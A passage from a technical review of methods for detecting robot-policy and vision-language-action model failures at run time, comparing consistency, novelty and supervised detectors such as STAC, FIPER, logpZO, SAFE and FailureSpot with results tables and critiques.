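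This explanation fits the pattern of errors. If successful calibration rollouts contain many large changes of plan, the threshold is high, so the monitor misses failures but raises few false alarms. The monitor showed this pattern in sorting, stacking and Push-T, the three tasks that Römer and colleagues describe as having many valid ways to act. But they did not measure how much of the total came from choices among those ways. The experiments with mirrored Push-T demonstrations showed that trained policies sometimes commit to one option almost from the start, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

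The other suspected cause is the running total, which tends to be higher in failed rollouts partly because they last longer. Römer and colleagues used the sum of the last 15 distances instead. On Agia and colleagues' published Push-T rollouts, STAC's balanced accuracy was then 0.71, down from above 0.90. The sliding window probably explains part of this drop, although the two groups also chose their thresholds differently. STAC kept its accuracy on the chair rollouts, which averaged only eight decisions, so the sum of the last 15 distances was often the same as the running total. Rollout length can't fully explain the higher totals, because Agia and colleagues found that totals also grew faster in failing rollouts.

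Some inconsistency may be harmless. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that consistent plans are not generally necessary for good performance on LIBERO, because their delayed policies succeeded while choosing a new action at every step.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) tries to separate harmless replanning from trouble by looking for changes that persist. Its score compares one chunk with the next and divides the mismatch by the robot's average velocity, because an error of a given size matters more in slow, precise movements. At each decision, it then smooths the score by adding 10% of the new value to 90% of the previous smoothed value, which dampens the effect of a single change of plan. Smoothing also delays alarms, because when the mismatch jumps to a new level and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven decisions to cover half the difference.

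### Learning from the emitted actions

Drawing dozens of samples at every decision is expensive for a large VLA. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use only the chunk that the policy outputs anyway. Write a_{t+i|t} for the action that the policy predicts at decision t for step t + i, and d for the number of values in one action. The monitor computes two numbers from each new chunk a_t:

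$$\mathrm{TCE}_t=\frac{1}{(H-h)\,d}\sum_{i=0}^{H-h-1}\bigl\|a_{t+i\mid t-h}-a_{t+i\mid t}\bigr\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{ACM}_t=\|a_t\|$$

Temporal consistency error (TCE) is the average squared difference between the old and new chunks over the steps they share. Action chunk magnitude (ACM) is the overall size of the commands. Huang and colleagues include ACM because oversized corrections often come before a failure.

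A small recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters receives both numbers and the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit. A numerical encoding of the task instruction sets its initial state. At each decision, the network outputs a probability of failure, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability so far passes a threshold. One call takes about 3 milliseconds.

Unlike STAC, ActProbe learns from labeled outcomes. Its training data include successful and failed rollouts, and every step of a failed rollout is labeled as a failure, even if the robot was still doing well at that point. ActProbe therefore needs examples of failure before it can be trained, although it may then work on tasks for which it has no such examples.

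Huang and colleagues tested this by training on some tasks and evaluating on others, with up to 50 rollouts per task. The table gives the AUROC on the unseen tasks, computed only from scores in the first quarter of each rollout. SAFE-MLP is a version of SAFE, a detector trained on the policy's internal features. STAC-Single is a version of STAC that compares single chunks instead of batches.

| Policy and benchmark | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single |
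|---|---|---|---|
| π0 on LIBERO | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.68 | n/a |
| GR00T on RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

On average, ActProbe led SAFE-MLP by 9 percentage points on unseen tasks but by only about 1 on tasks from the training set. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to internal features mixing the scene's appearance with the policy's behavior, which encourages a detector to memorize its training tasks. STAC-Single's results support this explanation, since it doesn't learn from failures yet beat SAFE-MLP on two of the three unseen sets where both could run. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so its chunks don't overlap and TCE measures only how much each action differs from the previous one.

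These early figures may partly reflect rollout length. A quarter of a failed rollout that runs to the time limit contains more decisions than a quarter of a quick success, and ActProbe uses elapsed time as an input.

The results also depend on a suitable instruction. For coffee-making tasks, the AUROC was 0.82 with the right instruction and 0.63 for a version trained without instructions. When Huang and colleagues substituted an instruction from an unrelated kind of task, the AUROC fell to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

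In a comparison of designs with π0.5 on RoboCasa, squared difference achieved a higher AUROC than MMD on unseen tasks (0.72 versus 0.66). This seems to conflict with Agia and colleagues' finding that simple distances raise too many false alarms. The results may differ because ActProbe learns how much inconsistency to expect, whereas Agia and colleagues compared their simple distance directly with a threshold. The policies' samples may also have varied less than in their experiments. A reproduction of FIPER reached 0.71 on the same unseen tasks, so ActProbe's main advantage over FIPER there is that it requires less computation.

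Transfer to a real robot was much less successful. Huang and colleagues took a detector trained and calibrated on simulated GR00T rollouts and applied it to recordings of a humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe classified 11 of 24 rollouts correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE-MLP and 1 for STAC-Single. Guessing would get about 12 right. STAC-Single's score suggests that the threshold set in simulation was badly wrong for the real robot. Recalibrating on a few real successes might help, but this experiment used none.

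ActProbe's other inputs could reveal some steady failures that TCE alone would miss. A stalled robot, for instance, produces unusually small commands while time runs out. But when a robot smoothly carries the wrong object at normal speed, its successive action chunks are consistent and ordinary in magnitude, so they give the detector little evidence of failure.

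## Novelty of what the robot observes

A monitor can examine the policy's input instead of its output by computing a novelty score, which measures how much the current observation differs from the training data. Kernel-variance heads produce one such score. Novelty scores need no extra action samples and can rise before the robot's motion changes.

### Why embeddings and not pixels

A policy's image encoder compresses each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers from which the rest of the network computes the actions. In the Push-T policy that Römer and colleagues used to test FIPER, an image contains 786,432 numbers and the embedding 64. Dimming the lights may hardly matter to the task, yet it changes far more pixels than moving a bowl 2 cm, which matters a great deal. The encoder learns together with the policy, so it tends to keep the details that affect the actions and drop the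 rest. Römer and colleagues found that a novelty score did much worse on raw images than on embeddings. They also say that a detector needs fewer example rollouts when it starts from features the policy has already learned.

Compression can also hide a dangerous difference. If every demonstration showed an empty bowl, training did not require the encoder to represent whether a bowl is full, so a full bowl may produce the same embedding as an empty one. In that case, the policy tilts the bowl as usual and spills the soup, while every score computed from the embedding stays the same. Even when the embedding contains the relevant detail, a score may depend little on it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found that their scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on visual features.

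### Three novelty scores

PCA-kmeans measures the distance to clusters of familiar embeddings:

1. Before deployment, the program finds the principal components of the training embeddings, which are the directions in which they vary most.
2. It keeps only the coordinates along these directions and groups the training embeddings into 64 clusters.
3. At run time, it converts the new embedding in the same way. The score is the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

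This method needs no neural network, but it ignores any direction in which the training data hardly vary. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and in training the first ranged from −10 to 10 while the second stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. If the program keeps only one component, it reduces a new embedding of (3, 5) to 3, which looks ordinary, although the second coordinate is 50 times its largest value in training. The Mahalanobis distance, which *VLA-FAIL* uses, avoids this problem by measuring each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction.

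Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks that receive the same embedding. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on familiar observations, and the score is the distance between the two outputs. The target's output is useful only because the predictor is unlikely to match it without training on similar examples.

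As a toy example, suppose the embedding is a single number z, the target computes z², and the training data contain only z = 0 and z = 1. A predictor that outputs z matches the target perfectly on both, but differs from it by 0.11 at z = 1.1 and by 6 at z = 3. In FIPER, the predictor has two more layers than the target so that it can match the target closely on familiar data. The predictor trains on the policy's own successful rollouts instead of the demonstrations, so small deviations that the policy usually recovers from count as familiar.

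logpZO, which Xu and colleagues introduced, uses a flow model that runs from observations to noise. Training pairs each familiar observation O with random noise Z and blends them as O + s(Z − O). The network f learns to predict the difference Z − O from the blend and the flow time s. At run time, the program takes a single step from the new observation and squares the length of the result:

$$\hat Z = O + f_\theta(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat Z \rVert^2$$

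Xu and colleagues reason that the flow maps a familiar observation to ordinary noise and an unfamiliar one to an improbable point far from zero. A related score, logpO, computes the probability of the observation itself. This requires adding up the divergence of the velocity field along the path, and the divergence is hard to estimate for long embeddings.

Taking only one step changes what logpZO measures. At s = 0, the network's input is O alone. If training pairs observations with noise at random, O contains no information about Z, so the best prediction of Z − O is −O, because Z averages zero. Ideally, then, Ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation, whereas a real noise sample of 64 numbers would have a squared length of about 64. The score in effect measures how badly the network reproduces −O, which makes it similar to RND with the observation itself as the target.

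### Nine scores compared

Xu and colleagues tested logpZO and eight other scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect. Six of the nine are learned scores, each of which requires training a network on successful demonstrations, and the other three are post-hoc scores, which don't.

| Score | Type | Input | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Learned | Observation | The one-step noise estimate is far from zero |
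| logpO | Learned | Observation | A flow model gives the observation a low probability |
| NatPN | Learned | Observation | There is little evidence about which of 64 clusters it belongs to |
| DER | Learned | Observation and actions | There is little evidence behind the predicted range of actions |
| RND | Learned | Observation and actions | The predictor fails to match the random target |
| CFM | Learned | Observation | The path from observation to noise is curved |
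| SPARC | Post-hoc | Actions | The planned motion is jerky |
| STAC | Post-hoc | Actions | Successive batches of plans conflict |
| PCA-kmeans | Post-hoc | Observation | The embedding is far from every familiar cluster |

The simulated tests used four robomimic tasks: putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can, hanging up a tool, and passing a hammer between two arms. For each task, a flow policy ran 1,000 unchanged rollouts and 2,000 in which the camera jumped up 10 cm partway through.

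Xu and colleagues tested two tasks on a real robot with two arms. In the first, the robot had to fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table. They made this harder by pulling the towel away after the first fold, or by starting with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar blue spatula. In the second, the robot had to set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill, with a green towel in place of the white and gray ones from training. Each hardware test had 20 or 50 rollouts.

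They ranked the scores by balanced accuracy and by a weighted accuracy, which gave 16 comparisons in simulation and 12 on the real robot.

| Score | In the top three, simulation (of 16) | First, simulation | In the top three, real robot (of 12) | First, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | at least 9 | 9 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | not run | not run |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

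Xu and colleagues conclude that learned scores outperform post-hoc ones. The table supports this well for logpZO but less clearly for learned scores in general. Of the post-hoc scores, STAC came first more often than the learned score RND in simulation, and PCA-kmeans almost matched RND on the real robot. They also tested twice as many learned scores as post-hoc ones, so a learned score was more likely to come first by chance.

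Some of the difference came from the thresholds, which varied over the rollout for the learned scores but stayed constant for STAC's running total. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a varying threshold on the nut task, its weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76 and its average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119. A successful rollout took about 151 steps, so the original alarms came too late to be useful. The varying threshold made STAC raise alarms earlier in all eight simulated settings but improved its weighted accuracy in only five.

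The weighted accuracy is questionable because its published formula multiplies the true positive rate by the share of successful rollouts. On the can task, where the policy succeeded in 98% of unchanged rollouts, a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 0.98. logpZO led mainly in this measure, while RND better balanced catching failures with avoiding false alarms.

Speed is a clearer advantage. logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 samples, which is why STAC did not run on the real robot. In the examples Xu and colleagues describe, logpZO detected failures in progress rather than predicting them, with alarms coming as the nut slipped from the gripper, as the arms dropped the hammer, or as a fold failed.

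### Success in unfamiliar scenes

The main objection to novelty scores is that policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes, as the LIBERO-Plus tests showed. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) provides another example, from five LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, 17 of 100 with a black rectangle covering part of the image, and all 100 with changed colors. It is hard to explain why the policy did better with changed colors than with unaltered images, but any alarm triggered by those colors would have been false.

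Xu and colleagues encountered the problem on their real robot. When they set thresholds using only rollouts from unchanged conditions, most scores flagged most rollouts in the changed scenes, and some true negative rates were close to zero. Setting thresholds with successful rollouts from the changed scenes helped, but engineers can do that only if they know about the change in advance. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures, but a robot that wipes the table clean with a green towel has still completed its task.

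Even a perfect novelty detector would have this problem. One task in the FIPER paper was to push two blocks into boxes of matching colors. The policy succeeded in 89% of 100 unchanged rollouts and 57% of 300 rollouts with different block sizes or box positions. A detector that flagged every changed scene and no unchanged one would catch 129 of the 140 failures (92%), but it would also flag 171 of the 260 successes (66%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. FIPER's RND score on its own did slightly worse than this hypothetical detector, catching 92% of failures in this task and flagging 74% of successes.

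A policy's own errors can also lead it into unfamiliar states, even when the scene hasn't been changed. On average, the RND score was higher in failed rollouts with unchanged scenes than in successful rollouts with changed ones. The score therefore contains information about failure, but the scores of individual rollouts in the two groups overlap considerably.

### FIPER's two conditions

FIPER raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. It measures novelty with RND and uncertainty with action-chunk entropy (ACE), the histogram score for the spread of sampled actions. Each score has its own window and threshold. If a policy has learned to handle a new background, the RND score may be high, but the sampled actions should still agree, so FIPER raises no alarm. If the policy is uncertain in a familiar scene, the RND score should stay low and prevent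 an alarm.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER in five environments. Two of them, simulated Push-T and the chair task on a real robot, used the rollouts that Agia and colleagues had published. The other three were:

- Sorting blocks, in simulation, with new block sizes and box positions.
- Stacking blocks, in simulation, with new block sizes and target positions. They counted one block in the target area as a success because complete stacks were too rare.
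- Folding a rope into a pretzel, on a real arm, with the rope moved or twisted about its own axis. A twisted rope looks normal at first but springs back after the robot lays down one end.

They used 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real task, both to train RND and to set the thresholds. The test sets had 300 to 800 rollouts per simulated task but only 20 per real task. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

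| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Mean detection time | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| logpZO | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| RND alone | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| ACE alone | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| FIPER | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

FIPER had the highest accuracy and TWA, but it interrupted 35% of successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy may be too low for an assembly line.

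The benefit of adding RND to ACE is less certain than the averages suggest. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.01 in sorting and not at all in stacking or Push-T. It rose by 0.03 in the pretzel task and by 0.16 in the chair task, so nearly all of the average gain comes from 40 real rollouts. In the simulated tasks, the RND score was probably above its threshold so often that it seldom blocked an alarm from ACE. Römer and colleagues also chose the window and threshold type that gave each method its best TWA on these same test tasks. Every method's results are therefore somewhat optimistic, and FIPER's may be more so because it had two windows to adjust.

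They also compared requiring both warnings (AND) with accepting either one (OR). The constant and band thresholds are designed to limit false alarms over a whole rollout. The step-by-step threshold is looser and compares each score with the scores of successful rollouts at the same step.

| Rule | Threshold | TPR | TNR | Mean detection time | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
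| AND | Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| AND | Band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| AND | Step by step | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| OR | Constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| OR | Band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| OR | Step by step | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

AND had higher balanced accuracy than OR with every type of threshold. With the band, AND reached the same accuracy as FIPER's usual version and flagged 16% of successes instead of 35%, but it missed 28% of failures and raised its alarms later. Römer and colleagues suggest using OR when a missed failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

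FIPER depends on most failures showing up in both observations and actions. *VLA-FAIL* assumes the opposite and raises an alarm when either its novelty score or its consistency score is high. In its experiments, the consistency score worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. The novelty score did better when the robot kept repeating a failed attempt or fell back on a default motion that did not fit the scene. A rule that required both scores to be high would miss any failure that only one detects.

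### Single scores, windows and running totals

FIPER adds up recent scores instead of raising an alarm over a single high one. Suppose each score in a good rollout has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the rollout has 50 independent decisions. If one high score were enough to raise an alarm, 64% of good rollouts would raise a false one. A higher threshold would prevent many of these alarms but miss modest increases that last. In a sum of w independent scores, a lasting increase grows with w while random fluctuations grow only with √w, so a window of 25 scores makes the increase five times larger relative to the fluctuations.

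A running total also smooths out fluctuations, but old scores delay the alarm. Suppose normal scores are about 1 and successful rollouts last 40 decisions. Their totals reach about 40, so engineers set a constant threshold of 42. If the score doubles after decision 20, the total passes 42 only after 12 more decisions. A window of five scores with a threshold of 7 would raise the alarm after three. The running total would also flag any rollout that lasted 43 decisions, even if every score was normal.

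In the FIPER experiments, single scores led to false alarms in most successful rollouts and made detection only slightly faster. Longer windows generally improved accuracy but delayed the alarms. The evidence against running totals is weaker. FIPER's best windows covered 25 and 50 decisions, but the longest Push-T rollout had 38 decisions and the longest chair rollout 22, so in these tasks at least one window was a running total. A running total could still raise early alarms because the step-by-step threshold grew with it.

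### Later tests of logpZO and random network distillation

Römer and colleagues tested both novelty scores again when they introduced VFD, the score for disagreement between velocity fields. The VFD and FIPER papers share a first author, so this is an independent test of logpZO but not of FIPER's version of RND. Much like logpZO, RND caught nearly all failures but raised many false alarms, flagging 65% of successes on LIBERO-Plus and 60% on the real arm. With changed lighting, both novelty scores flagged more than 70% of successes.

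In Push-T with unchanged scenes and a poorly trained policy, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 0.53 and RND had 0.50. Both are close to chance, as one would expect when a policy fails in familiar scenes.

These tests also cast doubt on FIPER's AND rule for VLAs. On the real arm, ACE detected only 22% of failures, and requiring an RND alarm as well could not have raised that figure at the same thresholds. Römer and colleagues did not test the combined monitor there.

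*VLA-FAIL*, from a different research group, compared the two scores with a Mahalanobis distance on six real tasks and two VLAs. All three used features from the policy's last layer. In a flow policy, these features depend on the random starting noise as well as the observation, so the detector computes them from one fixed noise sample at the start of the flow. The table gives the average area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the true positive rate, and an area of 1 is perfect.

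| Policy | RND | logpZO | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Neither RND nor logpZO was consistently better. With π0.5, logpZO scored 0.88 and RND 0.71 on one task, but logpZO scored 0.61 and RND 0.77 on another. Most results for these two scores come from a single training run, so the small differences between the averages mean little. The Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require training a network, performed about as well and took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO.

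The features mattered much more than the score. When the detector used features from random noise samples and all flow times instead of from the fixed sample, RND's result for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

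## Detectors trained on labelled successes and failures

A supervised detector is trained on rollouts that a person or a simulator has labelled as successes or failures, whereas most novelty and uncertainty scores need no examples of failure. Good policies rarely fail, so collecting enough failures takes many rollouts. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) collected training data by running the VLA π0 on a LIBERO suite, and only 16 of the 452 rollouts failed.

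### A value function for asking for help

Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, trained a value function together with a cloned policy for opening latched doors. A value function estimates from the current state how well the rollout will end. Here it is an extra output of the policy network, and its training target at step j is

$$G_j = \gamma^{\Delta_j}\, r$$

where r is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, γ is a number below 1, and Δ_j is the distance to the end of the rollout. In the simplest version, Δ_j is the number of steps left. With γ = 0.97, the target in a failed rollout is −1 at the end, −0.22 fifty steps earlier and −0.05 a hundred steps earlier. Early frames often look alike in successes and failures, and their targets are close to zero in both.

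Counting steps works less well when the robot stands still, because nearly identical images then have different targets. Gokmen and colleagues also tried measuring distance by how far the robot moved and by how much the camera image changed. The robot stops and calls a remote operator when the value stays below a threshold for a set number of frames.

The study used about 2,900 demonstrations and 9,000 labelled rollouts from more than 100 earlier policies, and held back a quarter of the rollouts for testing. The baseline classifier learned the same success or failure label for every frame of a rollout.

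| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Value, distance in time | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Value, distance in movement | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Value, distance in pixels | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The pixel version's accuracy of 0.89 and its other figures imply that it interrupted about 7% of successful rollouts. The paper's introduction gives 14%, which seems to be the share of alarms that were wrong. Gokmen and colleagues chose the threshold on the test rollouts, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The best setting waited for two seconds of low values. Waiting only half a second lowered F1 to 0.81, and catching 97% of failures meant accepting 57% false positives.

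The value function learns from the failures of older policies. If a new policy has learned to recover from a bad grip on the door handle, the value of that state may still be low and cause a false alarm. Gokmen and colleagues assume that each policy is better than the last, in which case the outdated values are more likely to cause false alarms than missed failures.

### Reading failure from a VLA's features

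A separate detector for each task is impractical for a VLA, which can receive a new instruction at any time. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one detector on several tasks and tested it on others. Its input is the hidden state of the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns it into actions. They first plotted these hidden states in two dimensions for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as a series of tokens. Failing rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region of the plot, although the plotting method did not use the success and failure labels.

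A VLA produces many such vectors at each decision. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce one for each token, and π0 produces one for each future action at each flow step. SAFE reduces them to a single vector e_t, for example the first, the last or the average, whichever works best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks. Gu and colleagues then tried two small networks.

SAFE-MLP applies a two-layer network g to each vector separately and adds up the results:

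$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr)$$

The function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. Training pushes s_t towards t throughout a failed rollout and towards 0 throughout a successful one. SAFE-LSTM is a recurrent network, so its score can depend on the order of events. With y_i = 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, it minimizes

$$L = -\sum_i\sum_t \bigl[\,y_i\log s_{i,t} + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_{i,t})\,\bigr]$$

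Both methods copy each rollout's single label to every step in it. Training typically takes less than a minute, and scoring adds less than a millisecond per decision.

Failed rollouts last longer than successful ones, so Gu and colleagues compared all rollouts of a task at the length of its shortest one to prevent duration from revealing the failures. The table gives the AUROC on seen tasks, which supplied the training data, and on unseen tasks. SimplerEnv is a simulator that imitates scenes from real robot datasets.

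| Policy and benchmark | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | Best alternative, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

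The last column is a demanding comparison because each row shows the best of many alternatives. SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78 on unseen tasks across the simulated benchmarks, and the best single alternative, a distance to stored features, averaged 0.74. The results also varied a lot with the choice of unseen tasks. For SAFE-MLP with π0 on LIBERO-Long, the standard deviation was 0.12.

The evidence on how early these detectors raise an alarm is mixed. SAFE-MLP detected 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO-Long after just the first step. An alarm that early can be based on little more than the starting scene and the instruction, so the detector may have recognized a hard task rather than an attempt going wrong. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

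*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* measured SAFE's delay on unseen LIBERO-Long tasks, using the language model GPT-5.2 to mark when the failure began in each video. With OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP's alarms came on average 27% of the rollout's length after that moment. With π0, SAFE-MLP's alarms came 5% after it, and SAFE-LSTM's came 4% before it. SAFE-MLP is probably late because its score is a running total.

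### One label for hundreds of steps

GPT-5.2 annotated failures as beginning, on average, 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts and 48% of the way through π0's. Nearly half of the steps that SAFE labels as failures for π0 therefore come before the failure begins.

These labels are correct for predicting whether the rollout will eventually fail. If three in ten rollouts fail after passing through the same early state, a well-fitted detector should output 0.3 for that state. But a few hundred rollouts contain few examples of each state, so a detector can memorize irrelevant details of the early steps in failed rollouts. The labels also give little information about when a failure begins.

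The detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* learns from the same rollout labels without copying them to every step. Its main loss compares a failed rollout f with a successful rollout g:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Bigl(0,\; m - \max_t s^f_t + \max_t s^g_t\Bigr)$$

This loss is zero when the highest score in the failed rollout exceeds the highest score in the successful one by at least the margin m. If m = 0.5 and these scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.2, and training raises the first score and lowers the second. The other steps of the failed rollout can still have low scores.

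Another loss makes the change in scores over time clearer. It treats the step with the sharpest rise in score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. Training starts with the main loss alone because the peaks are not informative at first. With OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 0.83 with the main loss alone, 0.58 with the other loss alone and 0.84 with both.

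| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| π0.5, real arm in a kitchen | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

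On LIBERO-Long, alarms for detected failures came before the annotated start of the failure, by 2% to 8% of the rollout's length on average. Training with the annotated start instead of the one the detector inferred did not consistently improve results, so the inferred start was apparently roughly right.

Copying the rollout label to every step, with everything else unchanged, reduced balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points. Such labels are probably less harmful than this drop suggests, since SAFE-MLP also uses them and scores only 4 to 5 points below Hide-and-Seek on the same tasks.

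### Labelling a few rollouts step by step

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, collected some labels for individual steps by going through videos frame by frame. They marked when the robot first clearly departed from the task, for example by missing an object, getting stuck or moving at random, and when it recovered, if it did. A missed grasp that the robot later corrects therefore counts as a failure until the robot recovers.

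To limit this work, FailureSpot trains in two stages:

1. It pretrains a detector on automatic labels computed from the actions. These combine the mismatch between successive chunks with the size of the planned and executed actions.
2. It selects the rollouts on which this detector is least certain, asks a person to label their steps, and fine-tunes the detector on them.

In the experiments, people labelled about 22 of 150 rollouts from three LIBERO-Long tasks. The table gives the AUROC on the other seven, unseen tasks for telling failing steps from normal ones and failed rollouts from successful ones.

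| Policy | FailureSpot-MLP, steps | SAFE-MLP, steps | FailureSpot-MLP, rollouts | SAFE-MLP, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.818 | 0.677 |
| π0-FAST | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.695 |
| OpenVLA | 0.630 | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.545 |

The gain is large for π0 and absent for OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suspect OpenVLA doesn't benefit because it predicts single actions, so there is no overlap to compare. A recurrent version did somewhat better with OpenVLA but still did not beat SAFE-LSTM on unseen tasks.

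For π0, a detector trained only on the automatic labels had an AUROC of 0.34 for individual steps, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, so it usually ranked failing steps below successful ones. π0 often failed by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces consistent chunks. The combined signal is also meant to grow with the size of the actions, which would give a stalled robot a low score. Yet fine-tuning on human labels raised the AUROC to 0.93, compared with 0.87 when pretraining used rollout labels instead. Perhaps the network learned to represent differences in motion from the automatic labels, then learned from the human labels which differences meant failure.

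The choice of rollouts also mattered. The AUROC was 0.80 when people labelled randomly chosen rollouts. Without pretraining, the same labelling budget gave only 0.62 on π0's unseen tasks, so a few step labels were not enough on their own.

At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of failure. This is limited evidence of good timing, because very early alarms in some rollouts can offset late ones in others. Ma and colleagues also found that threshold by comparing results on the test tasks.

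### Failure prediction in changed scenes

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested failure prediction in deliberately changed scenes. They ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks with the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus and recorded 751 successes and 649 failures. Their method first guesses the kind of change from the opening image and instruction. A logistic regression then combines this guess with 14 statistics of the actions so far and a compressed running average of the VLA's hidden states. They trained the regression on final outcomes and tested it each time on a task absent from training.

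| Detector | AUROC after 30 actions | AUROC after 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | 0.768 | 0.850 |
| ActProbe | 0.760 | 0.813 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.729 | 0.806 |

No rollout had finished by the 60th action, so the detectors could not benefit from differences in rollout length. But the guessed kind of change alone was enough to reach 0.67, because some changes caused many more failures than others. Camera changes led to failure in 77.5% of rollouts and layout changes in 27.5%. Since the training data included all seven kinds, the test doesn't show how the method would handle a new kind.

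These AUROC values also overstate how usable the method would be as an alarm, because a monitor acts the first time the score crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the score had crossed at least once by the 60th action in 84% of the rollouts that went on to fail and 51% of those that went on to succeed. The score at the 60th action alone flagged 71% of failures and 13% of successes.

SAFECAST, by Rajaprakash and colleagues, keeps SAFE's design but trains the detector and sets its threshold on data that also includes rollouts with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions. The table gives F1 scores in changed conditions, averaged over nine threshold settings.

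| Policy | Flag every rollout | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The extra rollouts helped with every policy. For π0 on the real arm, however, both detectors had a lower F1 than a rule that flags everything. That rule gets a high F1 when failures are common, but the result still suggests that the detectors missed many failures. Part of SAFECAST's gain may come simply from training on more failures. For π0 in simulation, the added rollouts raised the number of failures in the training set from 16 to 31.

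Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a detector entirely in simulation and used real rollouts only to set its threshold. It did better than a detector that used the smaller set of real rollouts for both training and setting the threshold. Training in simulation could reduce the number of real failures needed for training, although engineers would still have to anticipate the changes the robot will meet.

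### New tasks and new kinds of failure

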